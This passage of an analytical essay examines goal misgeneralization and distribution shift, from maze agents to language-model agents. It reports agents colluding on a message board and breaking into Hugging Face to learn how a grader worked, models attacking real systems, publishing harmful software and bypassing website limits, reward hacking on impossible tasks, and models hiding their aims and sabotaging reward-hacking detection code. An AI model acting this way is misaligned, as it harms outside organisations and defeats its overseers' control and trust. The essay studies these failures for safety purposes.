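A more basic objection to reading goals from behaviour comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). They write a policy π as p(R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. So the mouse in the corner could want the corner and be good at getting there. It could want the cheese and have a planner that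 always confuses cheese with corners. Or it could hate the corner and have a planner that always picks the worst action.

Watching the mouse in more mazes does not help, because each of these pairs predicts the same behaviour in every maze. Choosing the simplest pair does not help either. Any pair that produces π must contain roughly all the information in π, so it can hardly be simpler than π itself. Yet a trivial pair is almost that simple: its reward function gives 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair fits the behaviour perfectly but does nothing to explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann, who were writing about human preferences, concluded that inferring them requires extra assumptions about how people plan.

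*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure in which the supposed goal can depend only on things such as where the agent ends up, not on its actions. This avoids the trivial pair by ruling out "do whatever π does" as a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann and argues that no measure can be objective, whether it relies on the agent's behaviour or its internal states. For instance, a single tennis victory can satisfy the separate goals of winning the match, winning it by a certain margin and winning it within a certain time.

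Even if all this is true, goals can still be useful for prediction. Brown and Young's scores predicted choices in pairs that weren't used to fit them, which a list of past actions could not have done. The argument about game agents depends only on goals being useful in this way. A designer can predict that the mouse will go to the corner when the cheese moves without deciding what the mouse wants.

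Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of these agents, a network from Langosco and colleagues' experiments that had trained with the cheese within five squares of the upper right corner. At one stage of processing, the network holds 128 grids of numbers, and in 11 of them high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the contents of those 11 grids with the contents from a maze that had its cheese elsewhere. In 40% of 200 mazes, this changed the most probable move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed that move in only 11%.

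The researchers could often send the mouse to a chosen part of the maze by setting just one of the 32,768 numbers in the grids to a high value. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Part of the network therefore acted as a movable target, so in this case "goal" described something inside the network as well as a pattern in the mouse's path.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, which fits its behaviour better than either "cheese" or "corner" does. In about 5,200 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and was more likely to do so if the cheese was close to the point where the routes split. Using three distances, they could predict its choice in 82.4% of mazes.

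In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor, the output that chooses actions, had learned to move right, while the critic, the output that estimates how much reward will follow, had learned to assign high value to being at the end wall. The critic's estimates help train the actor. When the researchers showed the critic 950 images from different parts of levels, its estimates were much higher at the right-hand end than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through the wall all 114 times it got there.

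In CoinRun this disagreement had no effect after training, because only the actor chooses moves. In AlphaZero, the search uses both move probabilities and value estimates during play. If the two reflected different proxies, the agent's moves would depend on how the search balanced them, and possibly on how long the search ran.

### Whether the agents simply lacked a skill

A sceptic could call all of these competence failures, because the mouse only learned to find corners, not cheese, and the maze agents never learned to recognise a line. The flaw that made lines disappear supports this view, since an agent can hardly go to a line it cannot see.

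Shah and colleagues' requirement that the agent be capable of the intended goal is meant to exclude such cases. Armstrong and colleagues partly tested whether a CoinRun agent meets it. After the original training, their modified agent spent another 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, guided by its own estimate of what the reward had been and a person's single choice between two candidate goals. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The original training had taken on the order of 200 million steps, so the small amount of extra practice suggests that the agent already had most of the necessary skill. However, the method is proprietary, and the agent still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

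Mini and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the sceptic. Their network represented the cheese's position internally and took the cheese in most mazes, so a complete inability to detect cheese can't explain why it sometimes walked to the corner instead. For comparison, Langosco and colleagues produce a simple competence failure in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives.

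*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to make the distinction numerical. It compares an agent's return with what the agent could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random),

where "random" is the average return from random actions. Suppose a random mouse finds the cheese in 20% of mazes. A skilled mouse that could find it in 90% but goes to the corner, and so gets the cheese only 20% of the time, scores 0 for the goal of reaching cheese. A clumsy mouse that finds it in 60% of mazes, and could do no better, scores 1. Ordinary success rates would make the clumsy mouse look merely mediocre and would not explain the skilled mouse's failure at all. The difficulty is measuring what an agent could achieve separately from what it does.

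An agent might also be mistaken about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore evaluates an agent's behaviour against its beliefs as well as the facts. If a mouse's internal map wrongly showed cheese in the corner, going there would be a sensible way to pursue the right goal.

Some examples withstand the objection better than others. The maze network is the strongest evidence of a wrong goal, or at least a competing one. The agent that followed its partner could navigate and see its penalties, but it may have lacked the skill of using penalties to work out a new order. In the original colour-and-shape maze, poor visibility could explain part of the result.

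### Good behaviour and goals in large self-play systems

The premise that good behaviour does not show which goal an agent learned depends little on how this dispute ends. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents all learned to reach the yellow line, and nothing in their training returns indicated that some would later choose the gem and others the green line. Theorem 1 proves only that such policies exist, while these experiments show that ordinary training finds them, sometimes as the usual result. The experiments also fit the exception to the premise, that good behaviour is informative if training includes enough situations that distinguish the goals. In CoinRun, placing the coin elsewhere in a small share of training levels was enough to change what most agents learned.

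How far this applies to AlphaZero is uncertain, because the experiments did not test any large self-play system. The networks had a few million parameters, learned alone in mazes and simple video games, and chose their moves without search. The researchers also created the coincidences deliberately, by always placing the coin at the end or making every target yellow, whereas in self-play an improving opponent tends to break them.

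Some proxy goals could match the intended one through any amount of self-play, because the rules guarantee it. In Go, the second player usually receives a fixed number of extra points to make up for moving second. If an agent always trains with this compensation set to 7.5, then as the first player it wins exactly when it is at least 8 points ahead on the board, so "win" and "get 8 points ahead" would be the same goal throughout training. Researchers could change the compensation to 3.5, show the agent the new number, and see whether it still takes risks for points it no longer needs. They would also have to test the network without search, because a search that applies the new scoring rule might hide the network's preference.

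## What makes a world open

A Go agent can only meet positions that the rules allow, so researchers who suspect it has learned a proxy goal can set up a position to test for it. The fifth premise is that open worlds, where nobody can list everything that might happen, contain situations absent from training in which the intended goal and its proxies call for different actions. An agent in such a world will almost by definition meet unfamiliar situations, but the intended goal and its proxies may still call for the same actions in them.

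### Novelty as a broken assumption

From 2019 to 2023, DARPA ran a research programme on open-world AI called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). One of its tests was the altered Monopoly that Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' program played. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) quotes the programme's original announcement, which defined a situation as novel if it broke "implicit or explicit assumptions about an agent's model of the external world". That model covers other agents, the environment and their interactions.

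When DARPA (2019) launched the programme, it wanted agents that could recognise that the world had changed, work out how, adapt their response and update their model, all without stopping to retrain. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) explains that the programme also kept the teams that designed agents apart from the teams that invented the changes. Otherwise designers could have prepared their agents for the test, and the changes would not have been unexpected.

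Under this definition, novelty depends on the agent as well as the world. Snow violates the assumptions of a car that trained only in summer, but not those of a car that trained all year. Novelty can also occur in a game with fixed rules. Holder and colleagues' examples from chess include an opponent with a new opening strategy, and they cite the ring attacks on Go programs as novel behaviour by an adversary. Fixed rules do exclude new kinds of pieces, moves and ways to win, so a Go program under attack can still simulate any legal continuation and score the final board correctly.

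The definition concerns an agent's model, not its goal, and either can be wrong without the other. A car that skids on snow may have a poor model of the road but exactly the goal its designers intended, while the mouse that walks to the empty corner navigates without a mistake but has the wrong goal. The fifth premise therefore doesn't follow from the definition of an open world and needs evidence of what happens in such worlds.

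### Large games with fixed rules

People also call a video game "open-world" if players can roam freely in it. Kejriwal and Thomas put the war game StarCraft in this group and think agents that play it are the closest approximation so far to agents for open worlds. But StarCraft has a fixed set of units and commands and an exact rule for winning, so it is a closed domain with a very large number of situations.

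Minecraft, in which players gather materials and build whatever they like, is larger still. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a Minecraft world with a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of content. The number of possible worlds has about 2.6 billion digits, while the number of positions in Go has fewer than 200. An agent can train on only a tiny fraction of the situations in either game. But Minecraft's rules are fixed too, and SAIL-ON's evaluators had to build software that changed the game to test agents on novelty.

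Minecraft's physics is closed, but the game is a harder case than StarCraft because it has no rule that defines success for a player who wants to build a city. The player has a particular city in mind and would have to describe it to an agent, so the scoring is open.

A closed game can still cause the problem described in the fifth premise if it is so large that training misses the positions that separate two goals, but its designers can generate any position they think of. *NovPhy* (2023) points out that developers can predict only some of the novel situations in an open world, so they cannot prepare an agent for all of them. Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed go further with their big world hypothesis, which Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises as the view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so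 an agent's approximations need continual updating.

### Shifts caused by the world and by the agent

Some shifts would happen even if the agent did not exist. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a program that learns to predict crashes from summer data and then encounters snowy roads. A shift may also not be visible. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) describes a new tennis ball that looks like any other but bounces higher.

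Snow and bouncy balls mainly test an agent's skill, but other changes can make goals that led to the same behavior in training require different behavior. Suppose an AI fitness coach has learned to get its user to walk more, and in training every user who walked more became healthier. If the user breaks an ankle, more walking does harm, so a coach that pursues steps will give different advice from one that pursues health.

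The agent can also cause the shift itself, as the woodcutter did when it made trees scarce. Krueger and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict.

They simulated such a recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interested them. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The recommenders became accurate sooner, but their users' interests also changed faster and further.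 At accuracies above 60%, these recommenders caused more change than equally accurate ordinary ones, although the measure of success was the same for both.

A simpler experiment shows how this can happen. At each step, an agent either cooperates or defects. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but takes a full point off the next one. The agents were set to maximise only their immediate reward, so they should always have defected. Agents with ordinary policy training did, but agents with population-based training and many learners often cooperated, because learners that had put themselves in a better state scored higher and were copied. Moving learners between copies of the environment greatly reduced this effect, but did not work well for the news recommender.

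Designers therefore can't assume that the distribution will stay the same just because they haven't changed the environment. Krueger and colleagues add that some of these shifts are welcome. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions should make collisions rarer. A chess agent also influences which positions it faces, but the pieces return to their starting squares after every game, so its effects on the board don't build up.

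### Late rewards and unfamiliar plans

AlphaZero received an exact result at the end of every training game. Outside games, the result may arrive months later or never. For example, an AI Spanish tutor might be rewarded according to the student's exam result at the end of the year. Until then, it has to rely on its own estimate of the student's progress. If students who finished many lessons in training usually passed, the tutor may have learned to count finished lessons as progress. A new student who clicks through the lessons without reading them will then seem to be doing well until the exam.

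A late reward is itself a distribution shift only if the agent can observe its rewards and their absence is new to it. But it gives the agent more time to act on a wrong estimate after something else has changed. If rewards stop at release, the agent gets no correction. This doesn't harm a fixed policy if conditions stay the same, which is why AlphaZero needed no rewards in its matches.

An agent that plans can also steer itself into unfamiliar situations. For example, a delivery robot might have trained only on pavements, where the shortest route was always the one people wanted. If it starts planning its own routes, it may find a much shorter one across a flower bed. The environment hasn't changed, but the robot might never have reached the flower bed by repeating what it did in training.

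Searching through many plans also favours those the agent overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate for a randomly chosen plan is 0 on average, but the highest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 0.32. With ten plans, it would be about 0.15. If the errors are larger for plans unlike those in training, the search will tend to pick such plans more often.

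### Silver and Sutton's agents that learn from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton proposed a way to take reinforcement learning beyond games. They acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero did not progress from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems with many seemingly ill-defined rewards. Their solution is for agents to keep learning over months or years of continuous interaction with the world, and to take steps that bring no immediate benefit if they help in the long run.

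The rewards would come from measurable consequences rather than from experts who judge an action before anyone knows its effects. A user might ask for help with fitness, and a neural network would then turn measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The user's satisfaction would in turn adjust that network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, which we can write as

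lower level: find the policy π that maximises the average return under the reward R_φ;

upper level: adjust φ so that the resulting policy earns better feedback from the user.

Here φ stands for the adjustable values in the reward network. If the user with the broken ankle complains about being told to walk, the upper level can reduce the weight on steps, and the lower level then learns from the new reward. This way, a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

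Silver and Sutton see continued learning as partly an answer to changing conditions. A fixed system can become badly suited to its surroundings when hardware fails or a pandemic changes society, but an agent that keeps learning could adjust. It could also notice that its behaviour was causing distress and change course. They apply the same reasoning to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources. Signs of human concern could change the AI's reward long before that happened.

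They also accept that such agents would increase some risks. People would have fewer chances to intervene when an agent acted over long periods, and an agent that no longer thought in human terms could be harder to interpret. They compare adjusting the reward to how people revise the goals they set for one another, which does not guarantee perfect alignment either.

### Byrnes's argument about unfamiliar plans

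Byrnes replied that adjusting the reward would not help if every reward the network could produce was dangerous to maximise. Adding user feedback to the reward does not solve this, because the agent could score higher by pressuring people into giving good feedback.

Another part of Byrnes's argument would apply even if the reward were correct. The agents Byrnes has in mind use a learned value function, which estimates how much reward will follow, to choose between complex plans. Training brings this estimate close to the true reward in situations the agent has experienced. But an inventive plan is, almost by definition, unlike what the agent has experienced, so the estimate for that plan can differ from the true reward. Training can correct the estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan.

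For most plans, correcting a mistake after it happens is good enough. If AlphaZero overvalues an unusual sacrifice in training, it loses a game, and the loss lowers its estimate of that move. Byrnes is concerned with plans where a single mistake could leave designers unable to correct the agent, such as the agent copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward function.

Byrnes's example of value differing from reward is a person who avoids an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would favour the drug if the person took it, but the person expects addiction to be bad and never tries it. Some people with alcohol addiction even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes their own reward. Most of us would call these good decisions, but a designer of the reward system would see an agent overriding the design.

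This is a good argument that a wrong value estimate can matter most for inventive plans, but it doesn't show how often the estimate will be wrong. A new plan may combine familiar parts, and a value function can be accurate about things it has never seen. AlphaZero constantly evaluated new positions and still beat Stockfish, though its search could check estimates against the game's exact rule for winning. An agent planning in the real world has to predict the outcome with a learned model, and the reward it predicts is another learned estimate.

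Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered there. Two years earlier, Sutton had questioned the common belief that letting AI systems set their own goals would be catastrophic. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton compared such systems to people, who live together despite having different goals.

Both are now trying to build agents of roughly this kind. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left the company Keen in July 2026 to work on AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, was valued at $5 billion by September. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing agents. Whether success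 in games carries over to open worlds is therefore becoming a practical question.

### Whether new situations are new only on the surface

Even if open worlds are full of novelty, perhaps little of it separates goals. Kejriwal and Thomas describe two changes to Monopoly that look almost the same. Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two blue streets, and a player must own both to build on either. If both turn lime green, an agent can play as before. If only Boardwalk does, its owner gains a considerable advantage by being able to build there immediately, without owning Park Place.

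SAIL-ON's results give the sceptic some support. Holder and colleagues report that some agents that could not adapt still performed well after a change, because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed. They also found that how well an agent performed after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change.

Even a change that matters may not reveal which goal an agent has. The lime-green Boardwalk tests whether an agent notices an opportunity, whatever its goal. Adding more dice is a better test of goals. Kejriwal and Thomas explain that extra dice make complete colour groups less profitable, while owning all four railroads remains lucrative. An agent whose goal is to win should switch to railroads, but one that has learned to value colour groups for their own sake would keep collecting them.

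To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to measure how often new situations distinguish between goals. Let ν be the share of situations in use that are new, and δ the share of those new situations that are C-distinguishing for a particular proxy. If a policy always follows the proxy in the harmful way, new situations add more than νδC to its average loss across all situations. Suppose half of all situations are new and C is 0.9. This lower limit is 0.00045 if one new situation in a thousand is C-distinguishing, and 0.225 if half of them are.

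SAIL-ON's measures cannot be used to estimate δ. One of them divides an agent's performance after a change by the performance of a standard agent before it. If the standard agent won 60% of games before the change and the new agent won 45% afterwards, the score would be 0.75, whether the new agent lacked skill or had the wrong goal. To estimate δ, researchers would need to record new situations from actual use, work out which action best serves the intended goal and which best serves the proxy, and check which one the agent takes. They would also need to know that the agent was able to pursue the intended goal. If they examined 3,000 randomly chosen new situations and the two actions differed in none of them, they could be about 95% confident that δ was below one in a thousand.

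That estimate would cover only the proxy they had thought of, and it would be too low for an agent that seeks out the situations it values most. Snow falls regardless of what a car's designers wanted or what the car has learned. But the delivery robot's planner looks for short routes, so it is more likely than a random search to find places where a short route and a considerate one differ. The objection is therefore stronger against novelty from the world than against novelty produced by an agent's own search.

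### What a wrong goal can destroy

The importance of the remaining cases depends on what the agent can damage. The mouse that misses the cheese has a regret of 1, the highest possible, but its designers are no worse off than if they had never released it. Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible one, so the same regret can reflect either a missed opportunity or real harm.

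Marklund and colleagues therefore use two other points of comparison. The baseline value, V_base, is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, V_orth, is what they can expect from a sequence of states that has nothing to do with their preferences. Formally, that sequence is independent of the true reward and follows the probability distribution with the shortest description as a computer program. An agent's expected performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

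V ≤ η · V_orth + (1 − η) · V_base.

An agent at η = 0 does no better than having no agent, while one at η = 1 has wiped out everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one. A robot that knocks over a vase does only slightly worse than having no agent.

The researchers calculated both values in a 48-by-48 grid. Rewards are high around one randomly placed square and low around another. Past human activity has brought the world fairly close to the good square, and without an agent, people keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8 out of 10. About 4.1 of this comes from the favourable starting point and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path chosen without regard to the two squares is as likely to pass near the bad one as the good one. An agent with a value of 7 would do a little harm, while one with a value of 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

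Suppose people have spent years building a city in Minecraft before an agent arrives to help. If every cell then took on random contents, the city would disappear, and another would almost certainly not appear by chance. This would still be far better than the worst case, in which an agent deliberately built whatever the people hated most. Marklund and colleagues want a measure that fits an agent whose goal is misdirected rather than malicious.

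Unlike a world with a city in it, the starting position in chess contains nothing that people have built up and could lose, and a defeat doesn't affect the next game. If the designers care only about results, an arbitrary sequence of positions is worth about 0 to them, and so is having no agent. An agent with the wrong goal therefore leaves them about as well off as they would be without one.

The definition does not imply that an agent with a wrong goal will cause a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues abandoned an earlier version, based on what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, because it depended on non-obvious facts about the environment. An agent's effect also depends on its skill, and they expect that one taking random actions in Minecraft would hardly affect the city.

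A skilled agent could do much more damage without any hostility. For example, an agent might learn to gather stone in the wilderness, where its designers are happy for it to take any stone it finds. If they then put it to work beside the city, it could take stone from the walls of people's houses because that stone is nearest.

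## Whether the failures of current open-world agents come from distribution shift

Agents built on language models already act on real computers and websites, and some caused harm there in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic reported agents that broke into other organisations' systems or got around restrictions on websites. If distribution shift caused these failures, the agents should have behaved well under training conditions and badly only outside them. If the reward was at fault, the same kind of behaviour should already have earned reward in training. The agents may also have lacked a skill, such as telling a real system from a simulated one, rather than competently pursuing an unintended goal.

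### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

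Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into the program. But a published paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that a grader would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that used the wrong method. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flags alone would have been enough.

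Apart from that mistake, the agents were highly competent and understood the task. Their instructions made clear that they should use only the intended weakness, and METR reports that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

The failure therefore seems to lie in the agents' goals rather than their skills, but it is harder to say what those goals were. Wanting a passing score explains their interest in the grader, but not why some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that collected information for others. METR attributes the rush to join partly to a general inclination to help other agents.

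In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it believes the unauthorised cooperation began as a generalisation from training in which agents could delegate work to one another. In such training, the agents are partners on the same task, so helping one another helps complete it. On the message board, the other agents had different tasks, and helping them could mean attacking a company. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover an outside company's systems, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

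If OpenAI is right, this part of the incident is goal misgeneralization, much like the agent that kept following its partner through coloured spheres in the wrong order. The agents also caused the shift themselves, as can happen in an open world, because each message made the board more useful to the next agent that found it. OpenAI's explanation is still only a belief. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although METR had argued in July that investigators should ask this, as The Decoder reported.

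### Cheating that had already paid in training

The agents' search for ways to cheat required much less distribution shift. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another during training since May, and had also reached the internet during training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal research model and found that complex cheating became more common as the run went on. Agents looked for hidden files or grading code and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. Another agent, told to recreate a software package, exploited a flaw in its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward.

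The reward was at fault here, as it was in CoastRunners, which OpenAI uses as a comparison. A closer match between training and use would therefore not have helped. However, OpenAI concludes only that the reinforcement may have contributed to the July incident. A rising rate within one run does not show how the model would have behaved if cheating had never been rewarded. To find out, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model on corrected tasks.

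Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it flagged more than 10% of its production training environments (kinds of task, each with its software and scoring) for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. In February 2026, it discarded three days of one model's training after noticing two bad habits. The model exploited a faulty reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. It also wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, a habit carried over from tasks that mentioned one.

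Impossible tasks were probably the main trigger of the July incident. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the intended weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. An impossible task is a distinguishing situation because an agent can pass it only by cheating, while its designers would want it to stop and report the problem. On solvable tasks, "pass the test" and "do what the test asks" usually call for the same actions.

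Adding such situations to training helps only if the reward is right for them. In CoinRun, training on a few levels with the coin in an unusual place corrected most agents because the reward still came from the coin. If an impossible programming task rewards any agent that makes the tests pass, it teaches the agent to cheat. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* raises the possibility that reinforcement learning encourages cheating even when every reward is correct, for example by making models more persistent, but leaves the question open.

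### An exercise on the real internet

In Anthropic's best-documented incidents, the agents' instructions gave an incorrect description of their surroundings. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in cybersecurity exercises, with runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. The prompts stated that Claude, the company's AI model, had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In a sealed exercise, attacking anything within reach harms nobody, so "get the flag" and "get the flag without harming anyone" lead to the same behaviour. With the connection open, the two goals could lead to different behaviour. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

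In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its researchers resumed the runs from various points after changing the evidence the model saw. As with KataGo, an agent that carried on after learning the facts would be harder to call merely mistaken.

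| Model | What it wrote about its surroundings | What it did when the evidence was different |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real | Acted much the same when the evidence became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | They were a copy of the whole internet, and later that they were real | Stopped in the original run on realising this, but carried on in most reruns |
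| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company, but part of the exercise | Attacked significantly less often when given clues that nobody had authorised it |

Opus 4.7 seems mainly to have been mistaken about what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5's failure is harder to excuse, because separate copies of it were much more likely to recognise a real system when they saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task. The copies had the same skills, so a lack of skill cannot explain the difference. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it uses the term "recklessness" for the willingness to risk harm for the sake of the task.

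A faulty reward is a less obvious explanation here than in OpenAI's case. Anthropic found biased reasoning in transcripts from training, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the reward did not directly teach it. The company found no single root cause. In a simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

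The unusual situation clearly mattered. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. But an accidental internet connection cannot explain every incident. Evaluators at the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

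### Evaluation, internal use and public use

Milder failures also occurred in everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around the limits of its web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

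An agent that submits a form by mistake may have thought a real website was a test page, which would be a failure of competence. That explanation fits less well when an agent gets around a fee, because it has to find a way past a barrier. The agent may have learned from hacking exercises to treat barriers as part of the puzzle, a habit that could do harm on a real website, where a barrier usually reflects what the owner wants. To show that this happened, researchers would have to find the habit in training and check whether it earned reward.

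These incidents arose largely in evaluations and internal use, so a gap between training and public deployment cannot be the whole explanation. For OpenAI's models, the public setting may even have been safer. The July evaluations ran without the monitoring and filters that the company uses elsewhere. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software of public ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold. The agents' behaviour therefore depended heavily on their setting, and a good record in ChatGPT would have been a poor guide to what they might do in the test.

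Evaluations can also differ from training, as the misconfigured exercises did. Which cases get published depends on where companies look. For example, Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts drew heavily on its own tests and training tasks. Cheating also occurs outside such settings. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports sophisticated examples in models available to hundreds of millions of people.

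### Habits that spread to new situations

A faulty reward can affect far more than the tasks it was meant for. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a language model documents or instructions that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments where those cheats worked. These environments came from Claude's actual development, as IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* also notes.

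The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests, although no reward had directly taught it to do so. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to look well-behaved while hiding other aims. When they had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with people who had malicious aims.

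Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so testing only chats would have missed the problem. Changing the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable worked better. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The same actions earned reward with either prompt, so the reward alone cannot have determined what the model learned. The researchers had supplied the cheats and picked environments where they worked, so the study shows that such training can cause wider misbehaviour but doesn't measure how often ordinary training does.

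In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus on 80 environments with known flaws, and the habit spread less widely. The model behaved normally in ordinary conversations and scored slightly better on an automated alignment audit. But it would take harmful actions if it thought they would earn a high score, and its rate of cheating rose from 37% to 97% when tasks were impossible. As with the corner-seeking mouse, its good behaviour in most situations was a poor guide to its behaviour in the ones that mattered.

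Good behaviour can carry over too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how it acted when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero, although advising someone is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

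Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training that resembled the test less produced a broader improvement. This counts against the idea that agents behave well only in situations that match their training, though a low score on one fictional test is limited evidence about long tasks on real computers.

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, from Anthropic, is less encouraging. It states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true if some kinds of training generalize much better than others. In its September assessment, Anthropic also found that adding more alignment environments reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training. But nobody can yet reliably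 predict, before testing a model, how widely a particular lesson will generalize.

### What language models bring from human text

AlphaZero started from random play, so its preferences could come only from its reward, its own games and the design of its network and search. A language model brings much more to reinforcement learning. In its first stage of training, it learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, one small piece at a time. Training adjusts the network to reduce

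−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the next piece of text and p is the probability the network gives it after reading the earlier pieces. Nothing in this formula measures whether an agent achieved a goal. Yet the network learns how people describe helpful assistants, criminals and rebellious machines, and it can imitate all of them before it has earned any reward.

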